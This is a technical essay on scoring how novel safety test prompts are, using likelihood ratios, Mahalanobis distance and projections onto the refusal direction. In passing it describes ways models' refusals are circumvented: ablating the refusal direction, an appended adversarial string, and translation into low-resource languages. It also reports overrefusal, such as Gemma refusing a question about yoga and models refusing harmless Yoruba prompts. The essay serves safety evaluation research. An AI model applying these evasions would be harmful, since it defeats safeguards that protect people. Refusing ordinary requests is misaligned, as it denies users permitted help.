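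For safety prompts, the ratio should help detect plainly worded requests for new harms, which likelihood alone misses because the wording is ordinary. It may do worse than likelihood alone on coded requests, because scrambled letters are improbable under both models and the difference between two very low log-probabilities may be mostly noise. A tester would do well to report both perplexity and the ratio.

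Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, similarly object that ratio methods assume the base model covers every kind of anomaly. They also call the methods computationally prohibitive. The amount of computation matters for a filter that checks every message to a busy service, but scoring a few thousand test prompts only requires running each one through two models.

The worst results came from questions put to specialized chat models. Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood ratio on the question alone to separate school maths problems from general questions, using MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. Against one set of yes/no questions, the AUROC for the 7B version was 0.054, meaning that fine-tuning had almost always raised the likelihood of the general questions relative to that of the maths problems. Against questions about everyday physical tasks,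 the AUROC was 0.976. For a model fine-tuned on medicine, the AUROC was at least 0.90 on all three sets of general questions, while for one fine-tuned on law it was 0.25, 0.39 and 0.92.

They suggest that short questions carry too little information. The fine-tuning may instead have masked the questions, so their likelihood changed only as a side effect.

### Does safety fine-tuning meet the requirements?

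Safety fine-tuning is closer to the MetaMath case than to the newsgroup case. The ratio depends on the fine-tuned model having learned to predict the reference prompts, and many developers exclude the user's tokens from the training loss. So a high score would be evidence that the developer used similar prompts, but a low score would not be good evidence that it didn't.

The tester also needs the base model. Developers of open models often publish it alongside the chat version, as Meta did for Llama 3, but developers of closed commercial models generally don't. A published base model may not be the exact checkpoint the developer fine-tuned.

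The share of safety data in the fine-tuning set matters too. Suppose the fine-tuned model has perfectly learned a mixture in which a share w of prompts are safety prompts:

p_tuned(x) = w · p_safety(x) + (1 − w) · p_other(x)

For a prompt that could only have come from the safety part, the log-probability is log p_safety(x) + log w. If w is 1%, the log w term lowers the score by 4.6 nats for the whole prompt, which is tolerable if the score would otherwise have been 20. (A real model may also learn a small part of its data less thoroughly.) The bigger problem is the term for the rest of the fine-tuning data. An English question about bean stew probably resembles many of the ordinary requests in that data, so it gets a high score as well. The score then measures closeness to all of the fine-tuning data, and a tester can't isolate the distance from the safety prompts.

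Safety data is usually a minority of fine-tuning mixtures. Feng and colleagues' benchmark has 85,164 conversations with safety labels and 533,620 general fine-tuning examples.

### Fine-tuning a copy on chosen prompts

A tester with access to a model's weights can get around most of this by doing the fine-tuning themselves:

1. Collect reference prompts, such as a public set of harmful requests, and hold some back.
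2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the rest, counting every prompt token in the loss.
3. Score each test prompt as its log-probability under the copy minus its log-probability under the original.
4. Compare the result with the scores of the held-back prompts.

The copy serves only as a density estimator, a model of how probable each text is under the reference source. Zhang and colleagues trained for 10 to 20 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-back prompts. Held-back prompts matter because a copy can memorize a small reference set, and then even close paraphrases would look novel.

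If there is no public base model, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the chat model instead, but this makes the ratio harder to interpret. If the developer had already trained the chat model to predict similar prompts, further fine-tuning would raise their likelihood only a little, and the prompts would look less familiar than they are.

The tester knows exactly what the reference set contains, unlike with scores that depend on the developer's fine-tuning. But the tester collected that set, so it may differ from the data the developer used for fine-tuning.

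A tester who has examples of the novel texts can also fine-tune a second copy of the model on them and use it in place of the base model. In the text-message test, this raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000. But this method requires knowing in advance what the novel texts look like, so it is more a spam classifier than a measure of novelty.

### Likely prompts, unlikely refusals

Since chat models learn mostly from replies, it might seem natural to include the reply in the score. Zhang and colleagues did this for the specialized models: they had the fine-tuned model answer each question, then scored the answer given the question. For MetaMath and the yes/no questions, the AUROC rose from 0.054 to 0.716. (For the law model, the same score had an AUROC of 0.0045 on the questions about physical tasks, so it isn't reliable either.)

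This would be a mistake for safety prompts, because a prompt and the refusal to it can have very different likelihoods under the base model. The plain request is an ordinary English sentence, so it should be fairly likely under the base model. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured the likelihood of the replies. They paired four harmful prompts with various replies and computed the loss of Llama-3-8B, before any safety training, on the reply tokens. The loss was 6.74 for a fixed refusal, only slightly lower than the 7.09 for an arbitrary fixed string. It was 4.30 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 1.23 for safe replies written for the particular prompt. They call stock refusals an outlier mode, meaning a narrow set of replies improbable under the base model and nearly the same whatever the prompt.

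Base models may still refuse sometimes, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues cite evidence that they do. The wording of a particular refusal can be improbable even if refusing in some form is not, and the low loss on the tailored replies suggests this. The sample of four prompts is also very small.

Still, the effect on a combined score would be large. Suppose a stock refusal has ten tokens with a loss of 6.74 nats each under the base model and 0.1 nats each after safety training. The refusal alone adds about 66 nats to the likelihood ratio, while the Swahili request in the worked example scored 20. Every prompt the model refuses with the stock phrase would look familiar, and prompts it answers would look more novel. The tester would then find that the model fails on novel prompts, but only because the score already depends on whether the model refused.

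A failure to refuse also does not imply that the prompt is far from the safety data. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 9,000 benign instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with fixed refusals, then tested it on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. A judge model rated 41.9% of its replies as harmful. This rose to 79.8% after they fine-tuned it on another 10,000 benign instructions, even though the test prompts were as far from the safety data as before.

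## Mahalanobis distance in the model's hidden states

To choose the reference set for the likelihood ratio, a tester has to fine-tune a copy of the model. With hidden states, the tester only has to run the chosen prompts through the model, record a hidden state for each one, and measure how far a new prompt's hidden state lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference prompts' hidden states vary less.

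### The procedure

1. Choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model, such as the base model or the chat model), a layer, and a way to get one vector per prompt. The vector is usually the hidden state of the last token or the average over all tokens.
2. Run the n reference prompts through the model and store their vectors, each a list of d numbers.
3. Average the vectors to get the mean, μ.
4. Estimate the covariance matrix, Σ. This is a d × d table of how much each coordinate varies across the reference set and how much each pair of coordinates varies together.
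5. Run the new prompt through the model, take its vector h from the same layer and position, and compute the score below.
6. Compare the score with those of reference prompts that steps 3 and 4 did not use.

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance. Some papers report D² instead, which ranks prompts in the same order. If the coordinates are rotated so that the reference vectors' components are uncorrelated, Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, divides the squared deviation from the mean along each axis by the variance along that axis, and D² is the sum of these terms.

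Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and the reference prompts had mean (0, 0), a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(3²/9) = 1 and √(3²/0.25) = 6.

If the first coordinate represented the subject of a request and the second its language, (0, 3) could be a Swahili prompt and the reference set a collection of English ones. Replacing 20 of 1,000 reference prompts with prompts at (0, 3) moves the mean only to (0, 0.06), but it raises the variance along the second coordinate from 0.25 to 0.42, and the distance of (0, 3) falls from 6 to about 4.5. A similar effect over many coordinates may explain why 20 Swahili samples removed most of the false alarms that Feng and colleagues saw on Swahili conversations.

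The distance is also a likelihood in disguise. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to d dimensions) with mean μ and covariance Σ gives the point h this negative log-density:

−log p(h) = ½ D²(h) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

Here |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Only the first term depends on h, so the fitted Gaussian assigns a low density to a prompt with a large distance. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use this identity in *How is BERT surprised?* to score text at a model's intermediate layers, which don't produce token probabilities.

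Like other likelihood scores, Mahalanobis distance can fail to flag inputs that are too ordinary. Points drawn from a Gaussian in d dimensions have an average D² of d. With 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of them score within 300 of 4,096, and none scores close to zero. The mean has a D² of zero, so it is untypical even though it is the most probable point, like the 100 heads from the biased coin. A threshold that flags only large distances would miss it.

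### When there are too few reference prompts

The covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When it is estimated from 500 reference prompts, it has nonzero variance along at most 499 independent directions and none along the remaining 3,597 or more. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula can't be used as it stands.

The standard repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate Σ̂ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

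Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ) Σ̂ + λ v I

Here v is the average variance over the coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The resulting matrix has an inverse, but the score depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1, a direction in which the 500 prompts did not vary gets a variance of 0.1v, so a deviation in that direction adds ten times as much to D² as an equal deviation in a direction of average variance. Most of a new prompt's score may then come from directions about which the tester has no data. As λ approaches 1, the score approaches ordinary Euclidean distance, up to a constant factor.

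Plain distance did noticeably worse than Mahalanobis distance in one test. Li and colleagues used the hidden states of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to score pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the ungrammatical sentence scored higher. The accuracy was 0.830 with a full covariance matrix and 0.752 with a single variance for all directions. Using a separate variance for each coordinate but ignoring correlations gave 0.755, so the correlations accounted for nearly all of the gain.

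Having more prompts than dimensions is not enough either, because the estimate fits the particular prompts it came from. For vectors that really are Gaussian, with d = 768 and n = 1,000, the prompts used in the estimate have an average D² of 767, while fresh prompts from the same source average about 3,340. With 10,000 prompts, the average for fresh ones drops to about 830. Step 6 needs held-back prompts because nearly any new prompt would look novel without them.

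Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 sentences, but they used the vector of every token. At about 15 tokens per sentence, that gave them about 15,000 vectors in 768 dimensions. A tester who keeps one vector per prompt gets only 1,000 vectors from 1,000 prompts, and so may need more prompts than that. Many public collections of harmful prompts have only a few hundred.

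### Subtracting a background: results on summarization and translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested Mahalanobis distance on summarization and translation models. These models used an encoder to read the input and a separate decoder to write the output, whereas most current chat models use one stack of layers for both. For each input, the researchers averaged the encoder's last-layer hidden states over all tokens.

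They also proposed a relative distance, which carries the background correction from likelihoods over to hidden states. It takes a second Gaussian, fitted to a large and varied collection of text, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative distance = D²_reference(h) − D²_background(h)

A negative relative distance means that the input resembles the reference set more than it resembles text in general. In an invented example, an ordinary reference-style prompt that contains a rare surname has a D² of 140 to the reference set and 150 to the background, because the surname is unusual in both. A truly novel prompt in everyday wording scores 130 and 100. Plain distance wrongly ranks the surname prompt as more novel, while the relative distances, −10 and +30, rank the two correctly.

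For summarization, the reference set was 10,000 BBC news articles from the model's fine-tuning dataset, and the background set was 10,000 web documents. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing other kinds of text from held-out BBC articles.

| Novel set | Distance of the input | Relative distance of the input | Perplexity of the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News from CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.424 |
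| News from 38 publications | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.665 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.800 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.851 |

Plain distance already did well on the forum posts and dialogues, and the background correction helped most where the novel text was also news. The last column gives the perplexity of the summary that the model wrote, so the 0.424 does not show that the perplexity of a prompt would have failed on CNN articles. A bad summary can have a low perplexity, and Ren and colleagues mention that the model often produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article.

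In the same paper, distances in the decoder's hidden states for the summary separated the CNN and Daily Mail articles better than the input distances did (0.944 plain, 0.958 relative). For a safety prompt, though, a distance taken from the reply would depend on whether the model refused, just as the likelihood of the reply does.

A simple classifier trained to distinguish BBC articles from the web documents did even better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997. But its scores for other news and casual dialogue largely overlapped, while the relative distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the dialogues. The relative distance is therefore better for measuring how novel a prompt is, rather than only detecting whether it is novel.

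For translation, Ren and colleagues used an English–French model and 100,000 training sentences as the reference set. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.957 on verses of the Koran, 0.969 on film subtitles and 0.840 on medical text. Its AUROC on legal text was 0.389, so legal sentences usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the model's own domain. Plain distance was near chance on legal text (0.511). With a different web corpus as the background, the relative distance's AUROC fell to 0.269 on legal text but changed little on the other sets.

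This may be less of a failure than it looks. The experiment counted the legal text as novel because it came from another dataset, but it may not have been very different from the training domain. Of its distinct words, 48.8% also occurred in the training domain, the highest share of any set. The model also translated it best, with an average quality score of 0.781, against 0.674 for held-out text from the training domain and 0.491 for the Koran. The result is still a warning for safety testers. A request for a new kind of harm could look familiar in the same way if it shared most of its words with the reference prompts, and in that case the difference would matter.

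### One Gaussian for many kinds of prompt

A single Gaussian has one peak, but a set of safety prompts probably has several, one for each kind of harm. Suppose half the reference prompts are about weapons and cluster around (−5, 0), and the other half are about harassment and cluster around (5, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction within each cluster. A Gaussian fitted to all of them has its mean at (0, 0) and a variance of 26 along the first coordinate. A new prompt at (0, 0), where there are no reference prompts, gets a D² of 0. A prompt in the middle of the weapons cluster gets a D² of 25/26, or about 0.96, so it is scored as slightly more novel than the prompt at (0, 0).

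Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, raise this objection to Mahalanobis distance for models that generate text. They plotted the encoder states of translation models and found several clusters, with the fitted mean between them. In text classification, researchers avoid the problem by measuring the distance to the nearest class mean, but Darrin and colleagues note that text generation has no obvious classes.

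Many collections of safety prompts label each prompt with a category of harm, and these categories could serve as classes. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this case. It uses one mean per class and a single covariance matrix, estimated from each vector's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the smallest D² over the classes. In the example above, the prompt at (0, 0) would then score 25 instead of 0.

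They tested this on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it to classify users' requests by intent. On the CLINC150 assistant requests, the AUROC was 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's own confidence. Some of the errors came from wrong labels in the data, and others from requests that resembled a known intent. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a friend's text messages because the known intents included sending a text message. This error is worrying for safety testing because the two requests share most of their vocabulary but differ in whether the assistant should comply.

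It is unclear how much the Gaussian's single peak reduces accuracy in practice. When Li and colleagues replaced a single Gaussian with mixtures of several, accuracy on grammar rose from 0.830 to at most 0.849, with eight components. Sixteen components did slightly worse than one. But they were modelling token vectors from general English, which may not form clusters the way categories of harm would. The results in *RAINPROOF* also suggest a moderate handicap. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.92 when the input was in the wrong language for the translation model, compared with 0.95 for the best of the scores that Darrin and colleagues built from output probabilities. The AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.86 when the input was in the right language but from a different domain, and 0.84 and 0.86 when a chatbot received the wrong kind of conversation.

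Their test on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions, is closer to a chat model, and the results were poor. They asked BLOOMZ to translate sentences into English and tried to detect the German ones, because its developers had not deliberately trained it on German. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.66, and the best score of any kind reached 0.71. Large pretraining corpora contain a little of almost everything, so German may not have been very novel to BLOOMZ.

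A nearest-neighbour score, the distance from the new prompt to the k-th closest reference prompt, doesn't require fitting a Gaussian. Ren and colleagues tried this with k = 1,000. When scoring the input, it beat the relative distance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles (0.887 against 0.828) but did worse on the other four sets. Because it needs no covariance matrix, it is worth trying when the reference set is small, though k would have to be much smaller than 1,000.

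### Layer and token position

The score depends on the layer, and no one can tell in advance which layer will work best. In the grammar test, the best layer was 9 for BERT, 11 for RoBERTa and 6 for XLNet. Each model has 12 layers, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last one in all three.

The kinds of oddity that raise the distance also vary by layer. In the lower layers, the vectors of rare tokens lie far from the mean, so the distance partly measures word rarity, as perplexity does. This effect fades in higher layers. In RoBERTa, wrong word forms ("the boy eat the sandwich") raised the score from layers 3 and 4, while mismatches of meaning ("the house eats the sandwich") mostly raised it only from about layer 9. Sentences that were merely implausible ("the customer served the waitress") did not raise it at any layer, even though the model's token probabilities favoured the plausible version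 in some of those tests.

If chat models behave similarly, a tester who uses a low layer will mostly detect odd strings such as the coded request, and a plainly worded request for a new harm may not stand out at any layer. The experiments used small models that fill in missing words, so the layer numbers won't carry over. Reporting the score at several layers would be reasonable, because picking the layer with the best AUROC on known novel prompts tunes the score to those prompts, and a new kind of novelty may show up at a different layer.

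The choice of token also matters. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* used the first token's vector, which works for RoBERTa because its attention runs in both directions. In a chat model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector is the same for every prompt. The remaining options are the last token's vector or the average of the token vectors.

Averaging hidden states over a long prompt dilutes the effect of a short coded phrase, as averaging does for perplexity. An average over many tokens also varies less than an average over a few, so if the reference prompts are single sentences, a long prompt may land near the mean simply because it is long.

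The last token is a problematic place to measure distance because the model also uses its vector to prepare the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that the vector after the chat template's closing markers mostly reflects the tendency to refuse. A distance measured there is likely to be large for any prompt the model treats differently from the reference prompts, whatever the reason. The vector at the end of the user's message is not neutral either, since it mostly reflects harmfulness.

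### The choice of coordinates

The objection in Le Lan and Dinh (2020), *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, would apply even if the tester knew the true distribution of hidden states exactly. Probability density is probability per unit of volume, so a change of coordinates that stretches space around one point and squeezes it around another changes their densities, although the points still represent the same two prompts.

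For example, suppose the logarithm of some feature follows a standard normal distribution. On the raw scale, the value 0.1 has a density of 0.28 and the value 3 has a density of 0.07, so 3 looks more anomalous. On the log scale, the densities are 0.03 and 0.22, so 0.1 looks more anomalous, even though both scales contain the same information.

They prove that, under mild conditions, any distribution with a positive density everywhere has an invertible change of coordinates that gives each point whatever density you choose. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Tests based on the typical set have the same problem because they also start from the density.

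The proof shows that bad coordinates exist, but it doesn't show that a language model's hidden states are an example. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that practitioners rarely design features to defeat a density score. They worry instead that nobody chose the features with novelty in mind, which is true of hidden states because training shapes them to predict tokens.

A prompt's Mahalanobis distance stays the same if you apply any invertible linear map to the hidden states, such as a rotation or rescaling, and then re-estimate the mean and full covariance matrix. Shrinkage breaks this invariance because it depends on the choice of coordinates. The step from one layer of a model to the next is not linear, so differences between layers, like those in the grammar test, are to be expected.

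As a remedy, Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing by a second density so that the stretching factor cancels. This requires specifying the background distribution, which is a guess about what anomalies look like. The relative distance follows this method approximately. The cancellation is exact for true densities, but two Gaussians refitted in the new coordinates are generally not the same distributions as before, so the relative distance still varies somewhat with the layer.

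The formal result doesn't apply to perplexity, because a sequence of tokens has a probability and not a density. But the underlying difficulty remains, as Le Lan and Dinh note, because a text's probability still depends on arbitrary choices such as how the tokenizer splits it.

### Base checkpoint or chat checkpoint

A tester with access to both the base model and the chat model can compute the distance in either. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li compared pretrained RoBERTa with versions they had fine-tuned to classify the reference texts, and found that which worked better depended on the kind of novelty.

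When the novel texts came from a different source, Mahalanobis distance detected them better in the pretrained model than in fine-tuned versions. With long film reviews as the reference set and short ones as the novel set, its AUROC was 0.996 in the pretrained model and 0.893 after ordinary fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning tended to lower the AUROC further. With newsgroup posts as the reference set and pairs of sentences from a reasoning test as the novel set, the pretrained model separated the two perfectly, while one of the fine-tuned versions had an AUROC of 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten.

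When they split a single collection of news into two groups of topics and used one group as the reference set, the pretrained model was barely better than chance, at 0.550. Fine-tuning on the reference topics raised this to 0.877. (The nearest-neighbour score did much better than Mahalanobis distance here, with 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after.)

Their plots of the hidden states suggest why. The pretrained model puts text from one source into a single tight cluster, which makes text from other sources easy to distinguish but not new topics from the same source. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by topic. New topics then separate from the old ones, but text from other sources falls between the topic clusters, closer to the reference set than before.

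By analogy, distances in a base model should pick out the Swahili request, the coded request and the stew question against a reference set of English safety prompts, but should do badly on a new kind of harm described in plain English. It is harder to say whether a chat model would do better on the new harm. RoBERTa had learned to tell the reference topics apart, which is close to the distinction the test required. Safety fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to tell prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer, and that might not separate one kind of harm from another. Measuring the distance in both models takes little compute, and a prompt that is far from the reference set in only one of them is worth examining.

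### Distance to harmful and benign sets

Some detectors of harmful prompts from 2025 and 2026 use Mahalanobis distance in a different way. They fit one Gaussian to the hidden states of harmful prompts and another to those of benign prompts, and score a new prompt by the difference:

contrastive score = D²_benign(h) − D²_harmful(h)

This score has the same form as the relative distance, with benign prompts as the background and the sign reversed, so a high score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful set. It doesn't measure novelty, because a prompt unlike anything in either set is far from both, and subtracting one distance from the other removes whatever they have in common.

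This example uses two invented coordinates. The first reflects how harmful a request appears to the model, with a mean of 0 for the benign set and 4 for the harmful set. The second reflects how much the text differs from ordinary English, with a mean of 0 for both sets. All variances are 1. The model receives the coded request but can't decode it.

| Prompt | Position | D² to harmful set | D² to benign set | Smaller of the two | Contrastive score |
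| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | (4, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Swahili request | (3, 10) | 101 | 109 | 101 | 8 |
| Coded request | (2, 20) | 404 | 404 | 404 | 0 |
| Stew question | (0, 10) | 116 | 100 | 100 | −16 |

The contrastive score is a sensible harm classifier. It gives the plain request the highest score and does not flag the stew question, which distance from English prompts alone would flag. But it does not measure novelty, because the plain request is the least novel of the four prompts, and the coded request gets a zero, which an ordinary English prompt halfway between the two sets could also get. The smaller of the two distances is a better novelty score here, since it is large only when a prompt is unlike everything in both sets.

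When the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the contrastive score simplifies further. Ren and colleagues work this out for their relative distance, and the same algebra applies here. The squared terms in h cancel, leaving

contrastive score = 2 (μ_harmful − μ_benign)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The score is then a projection of the hidden state onto a single fixed direction, the difference between the two means adjusted for the covariance. Hidden states that differ only at right angles to this direction get the same score, however far apart they are.

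## Strength of activation along the refusal direction

A simpler way to get a fixed direction for such a projection is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts. Researchers call the result the refusal direction, because changing a model's hidden states along it changes whether the model refuses. A prompt's projection onto this direction might serve as a novelty score, since a harmful prompt that produces only a weak refusal signal may be unlike anything in the safety training data.

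### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Their procedure for each model was:

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model. Record the hidden states at every layer, at each template token that follows the user's message.
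2. For each combination of layer and token, subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.
3. Test the candidates on 32 more prompts of each type. Keep the vector whose removal does most to stop refusals and whose addition does most to cause them, with little other effect on the model.
4. Divide that vector by its length.

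In symbols:

r̂ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Many directions would separate the two groups of prompts, including irrelevant ones, such as one that tracks length if the harmful prompts happen to be shorter. The interventions in step 3 give stronger evidence that this direction affects refusal. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a separate test set, and removing the direction made them answer many of these. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths by no more than the margin of error.

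Arditi and colleagues call their work more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger". Their method leaves this open because it sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused them. Aziz and colleagues use almost the same construction and call the result a harmfulness direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the mean of prompts the model did not refuse from the mean of those it did. If a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones, the two methods should give similar vectors. The vectors can differ when the model answers harmful requests, which are the cases that interest a safety tester.

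### The projection as a score

The score of a new prompt with hidden state h is its projection onto the direction:

s(h) = r̂ᵀh

This multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching coordinate of r̂ and adds up the products.

Suppose again that hidden states have only two coordinates, with the harmless mean at (2, 1) and the harmful mean at (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless mean projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the harmful mean projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0.

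A prompt whose hidden state is (−3, 11) has a projection of −1.8 + 8.8 = 7.0, the same as the harmful mean, although the two points are 10 units apart, twice the distance between the harmful and harmless means. The projections are equal because the whole difference between the points is at right angles to the refusal direction.

In a real model, thousands of directions are at right angles to the refusal direction. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a prompt's state moves 64 units in a random direction, its projection onto the refusal direction typically changes by only about 1 unit (64 divided by the square root of 4,096). A prompt can therefore be very unusual and still have an ordinary projection. Mahalanobis distance would detect such a shift if the reference prompts varied little in the direction of the shift.

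Some studies use the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and the direction, which is the projection divided by the length of h. Unlike the projection, this score depends on the rest of the hidden state, so a low cosine can mean either that the refusal component is weak or that some unrelated component is large. The cosine is 0.99 for (5, 5) and 0.61 for the faraway prompt at (−3, 11), while the harmless mean at (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.89, higher than that of the faraway prompt.

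Neither number means much alone. A projection of 4, for example, is high or low only relative to the projections of known harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer and token position in the same model.

### From a weak signal to a novel prompt

The argument for using the projection as a novelty score would go like this:

1. The projection measures how strongly a model tends to refuse a prompt.
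2. Safety training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse prompts like those it was taught to refuse.
3. Therefore, a prompt with a weak projection is unlike the safety training prompts.

There is decent evidence that the projection measures the tendency to refuse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, used it to compare whole models. They computed refusal directions from the official chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran harmful prompts through 18 modified versions of these models and measured the cosine between the activations and the original directions. They converted the cosines to a score from 0 to 100, using other modified models to set the scale. This score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that a model did not comply with, and it put 127 of the 153 pairs of models in the correct order.

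The correlation has exceptions. One Gemma variant had a lower average cosine than the official model on direct harmful requests (−0.026 against 0.037) but complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%).

The same experiment casts doubt on the conclusion about novelty. Huang and colleagues used the same small set of prompts for every model, so the prompts' distance from the official model's safety training data did not change. The readings differed because later modifications had changed how the models process those prompts. A tester who took a weak reading as a sign of novelty would wrongly conclude that the prompts had become more novel.

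The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second claim. Even if every prompt resembling the refused training prompts had a strong projection, a weak projection could have causes other than novelty. The most common is that the prompt is harmless. Developers fine-tune models on large numbers of ordinary requests, so a question in English about bean stew is about as familiar as a prompt can be, yet its refusal signal should be very weak.

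The projections in the table are invented. They use the scale of the two-coordinate example, where the harmless mean is 2 and the harmful mean is 7. The reference set is all of the developer's English fine-tuning prompts, including the harmless ones.

| Prompt | Distance from the reference set | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Small | 7.0 |
| Stew question, asked in English | Small | 2.0 |
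| Swahili request | Large | 5.0 |
| Stew question, in Swahili | Large | 2.0 |
| Coded request that the model can't decode | Large | 2.5 |

If the tester counts any prompt with a projection below 4 as novel, the English stew question is a false alarm and the Swahili request is missed. Raising the threshold to 6 would catch the Swahili request but keep the false alarm. Comparing only harmful prompts would remove the false alarm, but someone would have to decide which prompts are harmful without relying on the model's projection.

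Strange wording can also leave the refusal signal intact. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refuses and appended a random string of tokens to each. These prompts should have high perplexity, and the developer is unlikely to have trained on anything similar, yet the cosine between the last token's activation and the refusal direction stayed high. When they instead appended a particular string known to defeat this model's refusals, the cosine fell to about the level of harmless prompts. Both strings are gibberish, so the drop doesn't come from a difference in how odd the prompts look. The test covered only one small model and one such string, but it shows that the refusal signal can differ between similarly odd prompts.

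### The refusal signal across languages

Translating a request is a better test of whether the signal weakens with distance, because the request itself stays the same. Aziz and colleagues sorted their 23 languages into tiers by share of Common Crawl. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Share of Common Crawl | Number of languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
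| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1% | 10 | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7 | 74.4% | 69.8% | 92.5% | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | 6 | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

They computed one direction per model from the pooled prompts of the ten top-tier languages, choosing the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Then they projected the last-token hidden states of prompts in all 23 languages onto that direction. The AUROCs mentioned earlier, mostly above 0.85, come from these projections, as do the lower scores for harmful prompts in the rarest languages.

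The projection can separate harmful from harmless prompts with a high AUROC even when the model refuses few of the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses when the projection is above 5. Harmful prompts project to around 7 in English and 4.5 in Khmer, while harmless ones project to around 2 in English and 1 in Khmer. The AUROC within Khmer could be nearly perfect, yet the model would answer most of the harmful requests. Consistent with this, a classifier using the projection often improved when the researchers reset its threshold with just one or two labelled prompts of each type in the new language.

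On average, the projection falls as a language gets rarer. This is the best evidence for using it as a novelty score, but it is weak. The tiers measure how much text in a language is on the web, which is a guide to pretraining but not to safety training. The result also comes from averages over hundreds of translated requests already known to be harmful. A tester with a single Khmer prompt that projects to 4.5 would need to know the usual range for harmful Khmer prompts to interpret it.

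Comparing a request with its own translation is more informative. If the English version projects to 7 and the Khmer version to 4.5, the drop must come from the change of language (or from a bad translation), because the harm is the same in both. The drop measures how much the refusal signal weakened, but it does not show whether Khmer was missing from the safety data or the model understands Khmer poorly.

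The projection also doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses. Aziz and colleagues added the refusal direction to the hidden states of prompts that their classifier labelled as harmful. This raised refusal rates, and in Qwen the lower-tier languages needed a larger addition to reach their peak refusal rate. But the models still answered some harmful requests. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of these requests for Qwen, 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma, so the models answered them even with the direction added.

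Unfamiliar languages can raise refusal rates as well as lower them. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, a West African language, and Gemma refused 30.4%, compared with 0.4% and 2.0% in English. These rates may be somewhat too high. A judge model labeled the refusals, and when the researchers checked 600 of its labels by hand, they found that it had wrongly counted 32 replies as refusals and missed 13 refusals.

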